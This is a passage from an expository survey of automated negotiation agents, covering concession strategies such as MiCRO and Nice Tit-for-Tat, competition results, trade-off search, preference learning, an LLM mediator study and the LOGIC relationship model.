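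A real concession can fail in the same way if the other side gains nothing from it. Suppose the buyer moves from *p* = *d* = 0.2 to *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.157. The buyer loses about 0.06 in utility. The supplier gains 0.03 from the higher price and loses 0.03 from the faster delivery, so its utility stays at 0.20. A supplier that matches changes in its own utility will therefore repeat its last offer. The buyer, having conceded and received nothing in return, may then treat the supplier as stubborn and stop conceding too.

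An agent called Nice Tit-for-Tat tries to avoid these problems. Its designers entered it in the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual tournament between negotiating programs. According to *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013), it starts by cooperating and then mirrors the other side's concessions, measured in its own utility. If an offer makes it worse off, it treats the offer as a mistake and waits instead of retaliating. It uses a model of its counterpart to look for replies that the other side will value, and it makes larger concessions when time is short.

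Two copies of it still averaged only 0.63 each across the competition's eight final scenarios. Two copies of IAMhaggler2011, which predicts the other side's future offers and plans its own concessions around them, averaged 0.78. Delay may be part of the reason, because some scenarios reduced the value of late deals.

### MiCRO: one small step at a time

De Jonge introduced a simpler form of matching in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022). The strategy is called MiCRO, for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers", and it counts the other side's offers without trying to measure what they are worth. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, give the steps:

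1. Before the negotiation, the agent lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself.
2. On each turn, it compares how many different offers each side has made. If the other side has made at least as many as it has, it proposes the next deal on its list.
3. If the other side has made fewer, it repeats one of its own earlier offers at random. It does the same if the next deal is worth less than its reservation value.
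4. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose, provided the offer also meets its reservation value.

Suppose price and delivery can each be only 0, 0.5 or 1, which leaves nine possible deals. If the buyer and the supplier both use MiCRO, they make these offers:

| Turn | *p* | *d* | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
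| Supplier | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Buyer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Supplier | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Buyer | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each side's smallest concession is on the issue it cares about least and the other side cares about most, which is delivery for the buyer and price for the supplier. The supplier was about to propose the same deal the buyer offers, so it accepts. They reach the efficient even split without any model of each other.

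MiCRO makes a new offer when both sides have made the same number of new offers, so two agents using it can't stall by waiting for each other. If the other side stops making new offers, MiCRO gets at most one offer ahead before it stops too.

A weakness of counting offers is that one new offer may concede much more than another. A supplier with hundreds of deals that it likes almost equally could propose them one by one while giving up almost nothing, whereas the buyer's successive offers might quickly become worse for the buyer. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues leave for future work tests against opponents that manipulate the pace.

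MiCRO finished ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition and second of 15 in 2023. De Jonge concluded from results like these that if an agent with no counterpart model can keep up with sophisticated agents, the competition's test problems may be too easy to show the value of modelling the counterpart. De Jonge intended MiCRO as a benchmark for other strategies and did not propose it for practical use.

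### Keeping pace with more than one counterpart

When three agents negotiate and all must accept the deal, MiCRO needs another way to judge whether the others have matched its concessions. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered comparing its count with that of the most active counterpart, the least active one, or the average, and chose the least active. If MiCRO followed the most active one, two MiCRO agents would keep conceding in response to each other while a third agent conceded nothing and benefited. Following the average could have the same result.

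The new rule could still cause a deadlock. An agent that was behind might keep accepting an offer that another agent kept repeating, because it preferred that offer to the next one on its own list. If the third agent kept rejecting the offer, nobody would propose anything new. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by counting the first acceptance of a deal as a new offer, since an agent concedes as much by accepting a deal as by proposing it.

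They tested this version against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions in ten scenarios, using every possible group of three, including groups with two or three copies of the same agent.

| Agent | Average utility | Utility when a deal was reached | Agreement rate | Average utility in a group of three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% | 0.837 |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% | 0.815 |
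| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% | 0.746 |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% | 0.851 |

MiCRO had the highest average, but its lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is about two standard errors and could be due to chance. PonPoko got the best terms when it reached a deal, but it failed to reach one more often than any other agent. Atlas3 almost always reached a deal but did worst for itself overall. However, a group of three Atlas3 agents did better than a group of three copies of any other agent.

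That group would not last if its members could change strategy. An agent that replaced Atlas3 with AgreeableAgent2018 while the other two kept Atlas3 would raise its own utility from 0.851 to 0.995. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues found two groups in which no agent could gain by switching alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. In one, all three agents used MiCRO, and switching would lower an agent's utility from 0.837 to 0.759 at best. In the other, all three used PonPoko, but each got only 0.746, and switching to MiCRO would lower an agent's utility by less than 0.003.

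MiCRO was not the best choice in every group. In a group with two AgreeableAgent2018 agents, PonPoko earned 0.918 and MiCRO 0.861. In a group with one MiCRO agent and one PonPoko agent, a second MiCRO agent earned 0.631, less than any of the other three strategies would have. A designer who doesn't know which strategies the other agents will use can't count on MiCRO earning the most.

### Competitors, matchers and conceders

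*Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents* (Baarslag, 2016) classifies agents by how they treat two simple opponents. One concedes steadily, and the other is a hardliner that repeats its favourite deal throughout.

| Class | Against the steady conceder | Against the hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Holds firm | Holds firm |
| Matcher | Concedes | Holds firm |
| Conceder | Concedes | Concedes |
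| Inverter | Holds firm | Concedes |

(A conceder in this table gives way to everyone, while a conceder in Faratin and colleagues' sense gives way early.)

To measure how far an agent gives way, Baarslag uses a concession rate:

Concession rate = (1 − lowest utility the agent asked for) / (1 − its utility from the other side's favourite deal)

The supplier's favourite deal gives the buyer 0, so a buyer that never asked for less than 0.70 would have a concession rate of 0.30.

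Baarslag and colleagues applied this measure to the eight finalists of the 2011 competition. In the tournament, each pair negotiated in eight scenarios with three minutes per session, and the organisers ranked each agent by its own average utility.

| Finalist | Tournament utility | Concession rate against the steady conceder | Concession rate against the hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
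| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.678 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Every finalist, even Nice Tit-for-Tat, conceded more to the hardliner than to the steady conceder, which is the opposite of matching. This is partly because a steady conceder soon offers something acceptable, so the negotiation ends before the agent has to concede much. Against a hardliner, the agent has the full three minutes to concede. Baarslag and colleagues also tested a Boulware agent, which conceded completely to the hardliner, as every agent that follows such a curve eventually does.

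Against the steady conceder, agents that conceded less got higher utility, and differences in concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in utility among the finalists and five simple benchmark agents. Against the hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to get higher utility, but concession rate accounted for only 20% of the variation. An agent that refuses to give in to a hardliner gets no deal and scores zero, while one that gives in gets some utility but gives a rival in the tournament its best possible score.

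### Who benefits from a tough agent

HardHeaded won with a fairly inflexible strategy that relied on settings its designers had fixed in advance. It did well because other agents adapted to its demands. Its results with IAMhaggler2011 show how much depended on the partner:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded and HardHeaded | 0.576 | 0.576 | 1.152 |
| HardHeaded and IAMhaggler2011 | 0.913 | 0.611 | 1.524 |
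| IAMhaggler2011 and IAMhaggler2011 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 1.552 |

HardHeaded and IAMhaggler2011 were each the better choice against the other. Toughness therefore works only while enough of the other agents concede. HardHeaded benefited because the ranking left out sessions between two copies of the same agent. In the scenario with the most possible deals, where an electricity company and a large customer negotiated over cuts in consumption, two copies of HardHeaded never reached an agreement.

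The seven pairings with the highest combined utility all included IAMhaggler2011, the finalist that conceded most to the steady conceder. It finished third because the ranking did not count its partners' gains. A company that owned both agents in a negotiation would probably have preferred it to the winner.

Gahboninho, the runner-up, used the first part of each negotiation to test whether the other side was adapting to it. It held firm if the other side was adapting and conceded if not. Baarslag and colleagues examined what would happen if eight agents could keep switching among the finalists' strategies. They found a stable mix of seven Gahboninho agents and one Nice Tit-for-Tat agent, but only 37% of the possible starting groups led to it. The rest ended in a cycle of switching in which agents using HardHeaded scored highest.

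Results also depended on the scenario. ValueModelAgent never accepted a deal worth less than 0.7 to it, before any reduction for delay. It had the best score in a scenario about choosing groceries, where both sides could do well, but averaged 0.04 in the electricity scenario and finished last overall.

In some scenarios, the organisers reduced the value of a deal by multiplying it by *d*^*t*, where *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. For the sale of a laptop, *d* was 0.424, so a deal kept 65% of its value halfway through and 42% at the deadline. IAMhaggler2011 scored highest in this scenario (0.750, against 0.669 for HardHeaded) and in the one with the next steepest discount. These results suggest conceding sooner when delay reduces a deal's value. However, both scenarios also had relatively few possible deals, including some that suited both sides, so the discount may not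 be the only reason for the high scores.

### When the agents will not meet again

Agents could not learn from one negotiation to the next under the 2011 rules, because the organisers started a fresh copy of each agent every time and prohibited it from saving data. HardHeaded could get 0.913 while its partner got 0.611, without the partner remembering it or going elsewhere next time, both of which the buyer's supplier could do. The competition held leagues for repeated negotiations in 2017 and 2018, but Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues say agents were still graded on average utility in those years. A designer who cares about goodwill would have to measure it separately.

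The agents could also exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, which let many of them find good deals by making large numbers of random offers. A buyer that sends a supplier five or six offers cannot search this way, and each offer has more influence on the supplier's opinion of the buyer.

Nice or Die, one of the 2011 scenarios, shows what agents can lose when they have no memory. It had only three possible deals. One gave each side 0.30, and each of the other two gave one side 1 and the other 0.16. IAMhaggler2011 averaged 0.300 there, the value of the even deal. Two agents that met repeatedly and took turns getting 1 would average 0.58 each, but the first to accept 0.16 would have to trust the other to return the favour.

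## Finding an offer the other side prefers at the same cost

A concession rule gives an agent a target utility, but many offers usually meet it. The buyer's last offer, *p* = *d* = 0.2, was worth 0.80 to the buyer, and so is every other offer for which 0.7*p* + 0.3*d* = 0.20. The value of these offers to the supplier varies. A trade-off offer is a new offer from this set that the agent expects the other side to prefer.

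### Four possible replies

The supplier has just asked for *p* = *d* = 0.8. The buyer could reply with any of these:

| Offer | What the buyer does | *p* | *d* | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeats its last offer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | Concedes on price | 0.343 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.243 |
| C | Concedes on delivery | 0.2 | 0.533 | 0.70 | 0.433 |
| D | Trades slower delivery for a lower price | 0 | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.467 |

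B and C each lower the buyer's utility by 0.10, but B raises the supplier's utility by only 0.043, while C raises it by 0.233. D raises it by 0.267 without lowering the buyer's utility. No other offer worth 0.80 to the buyer is better for the supplier, because the price is already at its lowest.

The buyer can also trade and concede in the same offer. If it is willing to go down to 0.70, it can propose *p* = 0 and *d* = 1, which also gives the supplier 0.70. B and C leave the buyer with the same 0.70 but give the supplier far less. However, in both D and this new offer, the buyer takes back a price it had already offered, which could matter for the relationship even though the supplier gains overall.

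### Searching near the other side's last offer

The buyer can calculate D only if it knows the supplier's formula. *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 2002) gives a method for agents that don't know their counterpart's formula. The agent considers all offers worth as much to it as its last one and picks the one most similar to the counterpart's last offer. The counterpart would presumably accept its own proposal, so it may also accept something close to it.

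To measure similarity, the agent first puts each issue on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compares two offers, *z* and *y*, issue by issue:

Similarity of *z* and *y* = sum over issues of weight × (1 − difference between *z* and *y* on that issue)

The weights are the agent's estimate of how much each issue matters to the counterpart. An issue such as colour has no natural order, so Faratin and colleagues score colours on several scales, including warmth and brightness. Red then scores closer to yellow than violet does.

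The algorithm searches as follows:

1. It starts from the counterpart's last offer and calculates how much utility the agent would have to gain to get back to its target. It divides this gain into equal steps.
2. It generates several random variations of the offer, each worth one step more to the agent. Each variation splits the gain among the issues differently.
3. It keeps the variation most similar to the counterpart's last offer.
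4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from there until it reaches the target.

The buyer would start at *p* = *d* = 0.8, which is worth 0.20 to it, and would need to gain 0.60. With three steps, each variation would add 0.20. The algorithm's average running time grows in proportion to the number of issues, but this version works only for linear additive utilities.

In the paper's example, a car dealer has offered a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks, and the customer has asked for a yellow one for £21,000 straight away. The algorithm finds three alternatives that are worth the same to the dealer:

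| Alternative | Price | Delivery | Similarity to the customer's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | £28,132 | 5 weeks | 0.839 |
| Red | £26,568 | 12 weeks | 0.828 |
| Violet | £28,506 | 7 weeks | 0.751 |

The dealer therefore offers the yellow car. The customer would get the right colour in half the time, but would pay £1,132 more than in the dealer's first offer. A customer who cared almost entirely about price would prefer the red car. Similarity only approximates what the customer wants, and how well it does so depends on the weights.

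### How accurate the weights need to be

The running example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose the buyer stays at 0.80 and minimises the weighted squared distance to the supplier's request:

Distance = *w*ₚ(*p* − 0.8)² + *w*ₐ(*d* − 0.8)²

Here *w*ₚ and *w*ₐ are the weights the buyer thinks the supplier gives to price and delivery.

| Weights the buyer assumes | *p* | *d* | Supplier's utility |
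|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.3 and 0.7) | 0.005 | 0.654 | 0.46 |
| Equal (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.076 | 0.490 | 0.37 |
| Reversed (0.7 and 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the supplier still gets most of the possible gain. With the weights reversed, it gains nothing because the buyer repeats its last offer. The reversed weights are the buyer's own, so a buyer that assumes the supplier shares its priorities will conclude there is nothing to trade.

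The choice of offer also depends on how the agent measures distance. Under the similarity formula, which does not square the differences, the buyer would choose D whenever it gave delivery a weight above 0.3. Equal weights would then work as well as the correct ones. But if the buyer gave delivery a weight below 0.3, it would offer *p* = 0.286 and *d* = 0. That offer is worth only 0.09 to the supplier, less than the one the supplier has already turned down.

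Faratin and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments where two agents negotiated over price, quality, time and the penalty for breaking the contract. One agent gave the most weight to quality and the other to price. The researchers varied how much the algorithm searched and what information it had about the other side's weights.

With 100 or 200 variations at each of 40 steps, knowing only the correct order of the weights worked about as well as knowing their exact values. Randomly drawn weights did significantly worse than any other setting. Faratin and colleagues therefore recommend equal weights for an agent that knows nothing about the other side. With only five variations per step, the new offer was never better for the other side than the one it replaced, and was usually worse.

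### Trading first and conceding when it stops working

After offer D, the buyer has no better trade left at 0.80, so it has to concede if the supplier still refuses. Faratin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing between trades and concessions. A "responsive" agent only conceded, a "serial" agent alternated between the two, and a "random" agent chose between them by chance. A "smart" agent traded until the two sides' offers stopped getting closer, then lowered its target by 0.05 and went back to trading.

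All the agents used equal weights and had a deadline of 20 offers. Two smart agents reached the highest combined utility. The other pairings did as follows:

| Pairing | Combined utility |
|---|---|
| Smart and serial | 1.27 |
| Serial and serial | 1.18 |
| Smart and random | 1.146 |
| Smart and responsive | 1.11 |
| Serial and responsive | 1.076 |
| Random and responsive | 1.06 |
| Random and random | 0.99 |

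Two smart agents needed 19 rounds, so they almost missed the deadline. A smart agent and a serial one took 14, and two serial agents took 13. Faratin and colleagues concluded that higher gains require more communication, but two random agents exchanged more messages than any pair except the two smart agents and still did worst. The researchers also warned that their results come from single cases rather than averages over many negotiations, so small differences in the table may mean little.

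### Learning the weights from bids

The other side's bids give some evidence of its weights. If a supplier lowers its price twice and never moves on delivery, delivery probably matters more to it. Jonker and Robu, in *Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation with Efficient Use of Incomplete Preference Information*, turned this idea into a rule for an agent that sells cars. Buyer and seller negotiate over the price and four accessories: a tow bar, air conditioning, speakers and a CD player. Each accessory has five quality levels, from "good" to "none". The seller assumes that the buyer prefers higher quality and counts how many levels the buyer drops between bids:

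| Levels dropped | Score for importance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 |

The seller then divides the unknown part of the buyer's weights in proportion to these scores. In the worked example, the buyer has revealed a weight of 0.176 for the tow bar, and the calculation also treats the weight on price as known, which leaves 0.235 for the other three accessories. Between its first two bids, the buyer drops two levels on air conditioning and three each on the speakers and the CD player, so their scores are 3, 1 and 1. The seller estimates weights of 0.141 for air conditioning and 0.047 for each of the others. The true weights are 0.176 and 0.029, so the estimates are rough but in the right order.

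This seller does not hold its utility fixed as in a pure trade-off offer. It decides how much to concede overall, and uses the weights to decide where. On each accessory it moves part of the way towards the buyer's last bid:

Share of the way = *τ* × (1 + (buyer's weight − seller's weight) / (buyer's weight + seller's weight))

In the example, *τ* is 0.3. The seller moves 51% of the way on the tow bar because it matters much more to the buyer than to the seller, but only about 13% on the CD player, which matters more to the seller. The seller then sets the price so that the whole offer is worth exactly what it had planned.

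Jonker, Robu and Treur (2007), in *An agent architecture for multi-attribute negotiation using incomplete preference information*, report the results when the two sides' priorities were as different as the tests allowed:

| What the seller knew | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing revealed, with or without guessing | 0.865 | 0.842 |
| One weight revealed | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| One weight revealed, plus guessing | 0.907 | 0.919 |
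| Two weights revealed | 0.883 | 0.872 |
| Two weights revealed, plus guessing | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| Three weights revealed, with or without guessing | 0.914 | 0.902 |

In this test, guessing and revealing one weight each achieved little alone, but together they worked about as well as revealing three weights. Guessing alone did help in some other tests. Across 96 negotiations, sharing weights or guessing raised utility by around 10% when priorities were fully opposed and by 3–4% when they were partly opposed. Utility did not improve when the two sides had the same priorities, because they had nothing to trade.

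These gains may be smaller elsewhere. Jonker and colleagues adjusted the importance scores to fit their car negotiations, and say other domains may need different ones. Some bidding styles also reveal nothing about the bidder's weights. A supplier that lowers price and delivery by equal amounts appears to weight them equally, whatever its real weights are. The buyer in the running example has seen only one request, so it has no changes to learn from and would have to start with equal weights.

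### Asking what is wrong with an offer

An agent can learn faster if the other side explains its refusals. Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2010), in *Strategies for Offer Generation and Relaxation in Fuzzy Constraint-Based Negotiation Models*, designed purchase dialogues that work this way. The buyer's agent sends a set of limits, such as a maximum price and a latest delivery date, instead of one complete offer. The limits come from fuzzy constraints, which the buyer can satisfy to different degrees. If a product in the seller's catalogue meets all the limits, the seller offers it. Otherwise, the seller can refuse or say which limits it would like the buyer to relax.

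The buyer loosens one limit at a time. It rules out any change that would make the deal too much worse for itself, then chooses the remaining change that best fits the seller's request. In the running example, the buyer might ask for *p* and *d* of at most 0.2, and the supplier might reply that it would rather have more time. That single reply gives the buyer the correct order of the supplier's weights, which was enough for the similarity method to work well.

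Lopez-Carmona and colleagues tested the dialogues with five constraints and catalogues of different sizes. Products that suited the buyer were less profitable for the seller than products that suited the buyer badly. One product was worth 0.7 to both sides, and the researchers counted how often the agents found it in 300 negotiations per setting. When the seller gave plain refusals, the agents found it about 10% of the time, or somewhat more often in the smallest catalogues. When the seller asked for specific changes, the success rate improved by about 200% to 325%. Because the rate started so low, the agents probably still missed the best product in most negotiations with larger catalogues.

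The requests helped only if the seller considered both its own profit and how close each product came to what the buyer had asked for. A seller that steered the buyer towards the most profitable products, or one that considered only how close each product came, did no better than a seller that simply refused.

When the buyer also told the seller how important each limit was, the results fell back almost to the level of plain refusals, because the ratings distorted the seller's estimate of which products the buyer might accept. This may be a flaw in how the seller used the ratings, but a designer should still test whether each additional piece of information improves the deals.

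### Letting a neutral program hear both sides

Both sides could instead tell their preferences to a third party that looks for a better deal. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985 doing this after the two sides have agreed on a deal. The third party suggests a replacement, and the original deal stands unless both sides accept the new one. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested this procedure with a language model as the third party, called an "information fiduciary" because it must not use what one side tells it against that side.

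Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In half of the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It could read the agreement and the negotiation transcript, but it had access to a person's confidential instructions only if that person chose to share them. A second GPT-4.1 agent then used both interviews to write a new proposal.

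Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair both refused. People who had gone through the procedure also gave higher ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
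| Think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant.

Earlier software had much less success. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of a system called Inspire, in which 163 pairs had reached an inefficient deal. Only 52 of them entered the stage for improving it, and 21 ended up with a better one. Inspire relied on preferences that people had stated before negotiating and could not change afterwards, and the pairs had to start negotiating again. The language model asked people for their current preferences and wrote the new deal itself.

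The interviews also helped rule out ideas. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, but only 29 people clearly wanted it.

However, the model did not usually find trades like offer D. It kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would transfer the domain. Few pairs had included such terms in their first agreement. Suppose the buyer and the supplier in the running example had settled on the halfway deal, worth 0.50 to each. They could both get 0.70, but only by changing both the price and the delivery time. A mediator that kept the price the same could help them only by finding a third issue to add.

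The 87% acceptance rate is also weaker evidence of better deals than it may seem. Yang and Nyarko did not score the deals, so they can't say how much value the new terms added. They acknowledge that the interview itself, or the promise of a "win-win" proposal, may have made people more satisfied. Before negotiating, people in the model group read instructions to expect such a proposal. Everyone also read that their bonus depended on the whole agreement, including terms other than price, which gave them a reason to accept extra terms they cared little about.

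### How the other side can exploit what it learns

An agent that never states its preferences still reveals something about them when it makes a trade-off offer. If the supplier knows that offers A and D are worth the same to the buyer, it can infer that the buyer would accept 0.467 more delay to lower the price by 0.2. Price therefore matters about 2.3 times (0.467/0.2) as much to the buyer as delivery, which gives the buyer's exact weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

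Knowing only the buyer's weights, the supplier cannot work out the worst deal the buyer would accept. If it also knew that the buyer's reservation value was 0.35, it could demand *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 1. This deal is efficient, but the supplier would get 0.85 and the buyer would gain nothing over its other option. An agent that shares its weights to find better trades therefore still has good reason to keep its reservation value private.

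An agent may also lie about its weights. Jonker and Robu's design discourages exaggeration by scaling the declared weights so that they add up to 1. An agent that overstates the weight of one issue therefore understates the others, and may get smaller concessions on them. In the running example, a supplier that claimed the reversed weights would be offered 0.20 instead of 0.46. But the lie could still help the supplier later. Once the buyer believed that price was the supplier's main concern, the supplier could "give up" a high price and ask for a lot in return. It could create the same impression without declaring any weights, by refusing to concede on price in its early bids.

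As a second safeguard, Jonker and Robu's agent stops negotiating if the other side concedes too little over several bids. In their first paper, they reported no obvious way for people to exploit the system in a single negotiation. But the 2007 paper reports that, of more than 70 students who negotiated against the agents, about four set out to manipulate them and succeeded. Jonker and colleagues accept that a dedicated opponent can manipulate the agents, and they do not prove that telling the truth is an agent's best strategy.

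Yang and Nyarko propose waiting until there is a deal before sharing information the other side could exploit. A buyer who urgently needs a domain has to hide the deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could charge more. Once they have agreed on a price, the seller can't raise it without the buyer's consent. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, when doing so could have increased price competition, compared with 94% of winners afterwards.

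The third party also has to be trustworthy. Jonker and Robu decided against a mediator because an agent may be unable to check whether the mediator favours the other side or stores the information it receives. Yang and Nyarko discuss a related legal objection from Lina Khan and David Pozen, who argue that a company's duty to its users conflicts with its duty to its shareholders. Others reply that the law already deals with people who owe duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko add that their model served two people in a single transaction and made no money from their information. A commercial service that handled thousands of negotiations might have more reason to use the information it collected.

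Waiting for a deal also protects the buyer less if it will negotiate with the same supplier again next month. Even if the model keeps the interviews confidential, its proposal can reveal information about the buyer. If the model suggests slower delivery and the buyer accepts, the supplier learns that the buyer can wait and can use that when they negotiate the next order.

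## Choosing the offer by its effect on the relationship

Offers A and D are each worth 0.80 to the buyer, so it needs another way to choose between them. If it will order from the same supplier next month, it can compare how each offer affects the relationship. Carles Sierra and John Debenham designed a model for this situation in *The LOGIC negotiation model*. It treats competing and cooperating as two ends of a range, and a pair of agents can move along that range as they share more with each other. An agent's attitude then depends on its past dealings instead of on a weight the designer fixes in advance.

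In Debenham and Sierra's *Agent-Based Negotiation in Uncertain Environments*, the agent tries in every exchange to meet an immediate need in a way that also develops the relationship in the intended direction.

### Five topics, each valued in two ways

LOGIC stands for legitimacy, options, goals, independence and commitment. Sierra and Debenham took these topics from *Getting to Yes*, a guide for human negotiators. The last column shows what the buyer in the running example might tell the supplier about each topic.

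| Topic | Question | What the buyer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | What makes a deal fair? | Other customers pay less for this part |
| Options | Which deals could we accept? | An offer, such as *p* = *d* = 0.2 |
| Goals | What do we need, and why? | The parts are for stock |
| Independence | What will we do without a deal? | Another supplier has made an offer |
| Commitment | What have we already promised? | A customer expects delivery in June |

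One message can cover several topics. *Information-based Deliberation* (Sierra and Debenham, 2008) gives the example of a customer who tells a seller that they won't pay more for a wine than John, another seller, charges. The seller learns which deals the customer would accept and that the customer can buy elsewhere.

The agent values each message as information and as utility. It calculates the information value as the reduction in the recipient's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The utility value is the gain from the terms on offer. Debenham (2009), in *Modelling Trust, Honour and Reliability in Business Relationships*, notes that an agent can always calculate the information in a remark such as "Today is Tuesday", but may struggle to calculate its utility.

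The buyer keeps two sets of ten numbers, with two values for each of five topics. One set records what it has received from the supplier, and the other records what it has given. The two sets together are the intimacy of the relationship. Subtracting one set from the other, number by number, gives the balance.

The buyer can't observe what its own messages are worth to the supplier, so it assumes the supplier reasons the same way it does. This can distort the record, because a price concession costs the buyer more than it brings the supplier. A buyer that regularly applies its own weights to such concessions will believe the supplier owes it something.

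### Comparing promises with deliveries

An agent also has to judge how far to believe what it hears. In Debenham's example, an agent announces that it is hungry and then buys a book, so the seller concludes that it had some other goal. The model includes a neutral "institution" agent that reports promptly and honestly what each side does after signing. The buyer uses these reports to predict how the supplier will behave, and compares the prediction with the best it could reasonably hope for:

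Confidence = 1 − sum over outcomes of ideal probability × log(ideal probability / expected probability)

Suppose an ideal supplier delivers on time in 90% of cases and late in 10%. If the buyer expects the same of its own supplier, its confidence is 1, the maximum. If the buyer expects only 60% of deliveries to be on time, its confidence is about 0.77 (with natural logarithms).

Experience with one product also changes what the agent expects for similar ones. *Unifying Trust, Honour and Reliability* (Debenham and Sierra, 2008) describes a customer whose butcher has broken promises about red meat and who now expects much the same with poultry.

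The assumption that the reporter is honest is a strong one. A buyer can see when the goods arrive, but it may never find out whether the supplier really had another customer waiting.

### What counts as fair

People apply different standards of fairness in different relationships, so the aim is not always a balance of zero. Sierra and Debenham draw on psychological studies that distinguish three such standards. Under equity, people receive shares in proportion to what they put in, as shareholders do. Under equality, they receive equal shares, like two friends eating a cake that one of them baked. Under need, whoever needs something most gets it, as when food is scarce and a mother gives it all to her baby. People use need more in closer relationships and equity more in distant ones.

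Sierra and Debenham illustrate how the standard could vary by topic as well as by partner:

| Relationship with | Standard of fairness |
|---|---|
| A new trading partner | Equity on every topic |
| My butcher | Need for goals, equity for everything else |
| My boss | Equality for independence, equity for everything else |
| My partner | Equality for legitimacy, need for goals and independence, a mixture for options and commitment |
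| My children | Need on every topic |

Under the mixture, partners share burdens by equity and benefits by equality. The general pattern comes from the psychological studies, but the individual entries are only examples.

An agent can also use the balance to work out how the other side sees the relationship. If the supplier answers every question the buyer asks, asks nothing in return and never complains, it probably sees the relationship as close.

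### Greed, altruism and a random stance

Intimacy affects which deals an agent accepts. The buyer gives each proposal a score:

Score = (supplier's need for what it gets / buyer's need for what it gets)^*h* × (worth to the buyer of what it gets / worth to the supplier of what it gets)^*g* × (market value of what the buyer gets / market value of what the supplier gets)

Here *g* is the buyer's greed and *h* is its altruism, both from 0 to 1. The buyer is uncertain about most of these quantities, so it accepts if the score is likely enough to reach a threshold *s* close to 1.

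Two strangers might begin with greed *g* = 1 and altruism *h* = 0. As they tell each other more about which deals they could accept, greed falls towards 0. As they share more about the other topics, including their needs, altruism rises towards 1. The buyer's standard so moves from equity to equality and then to need.

Suppose the supplier wants payment in advance for a shipment. At market prices, the shipment is worth 0.9 times the payment. It is worth 0.8 times as much to the buyer as the payment is to the supplier, but the supplier needs the cash 1.5 times as strongly as the buyer needs the goods. With certain values and a threshold of 1, the buyer would decide as follows:

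| Relationship | *g* | *h* | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | Refuse |
| Familiar with each other's options | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | Refuse |
| Familiar with each other's needs | 0 | 1 | 1.35 | Accept |

A greedy agent in this model is more hostile than a purely competitive one. A competitive buyer ignores what the supplier gains, while a greedy buyer's score falls as the supplier gains more. The greedy buyer would count the supplier's large gain from offer D against the offer, even though D leaves the buyer no worse off.

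The way greed falls may also be open to abuse. Greed falls as the two sides exchange more information about their options, whether or not revealing it put either side at a disadvantage. A supplier could therefore make the buyer easier to satisfy by describing at length all the deals it would gladly accept.

The threshold *s* comes from the agent's stance, a set of random multipliers that make it sometimes tougher and sometimes friendlier. Books on negotiation advise people not to be predictable, even with close partners. The agent draws each multiplier from between 1/*l* and *l*, and *l* gets closer to 1 as intimacy grows. If *l* is 1.25, the threshold can be from 0.80 to 1.25, so the buyer would sometimes accept the deal that scores 0.90. An agent can also raise *s* early to make its opening offers more ambitious, but if *s* is far above 1, there may be no deal it would accept.

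### Working out how much to give

After each negotiation, the agent updates its intimacy record. For any one of the numbers, let *V* be the present standing and *N* the contribution made in the latest negotiation:

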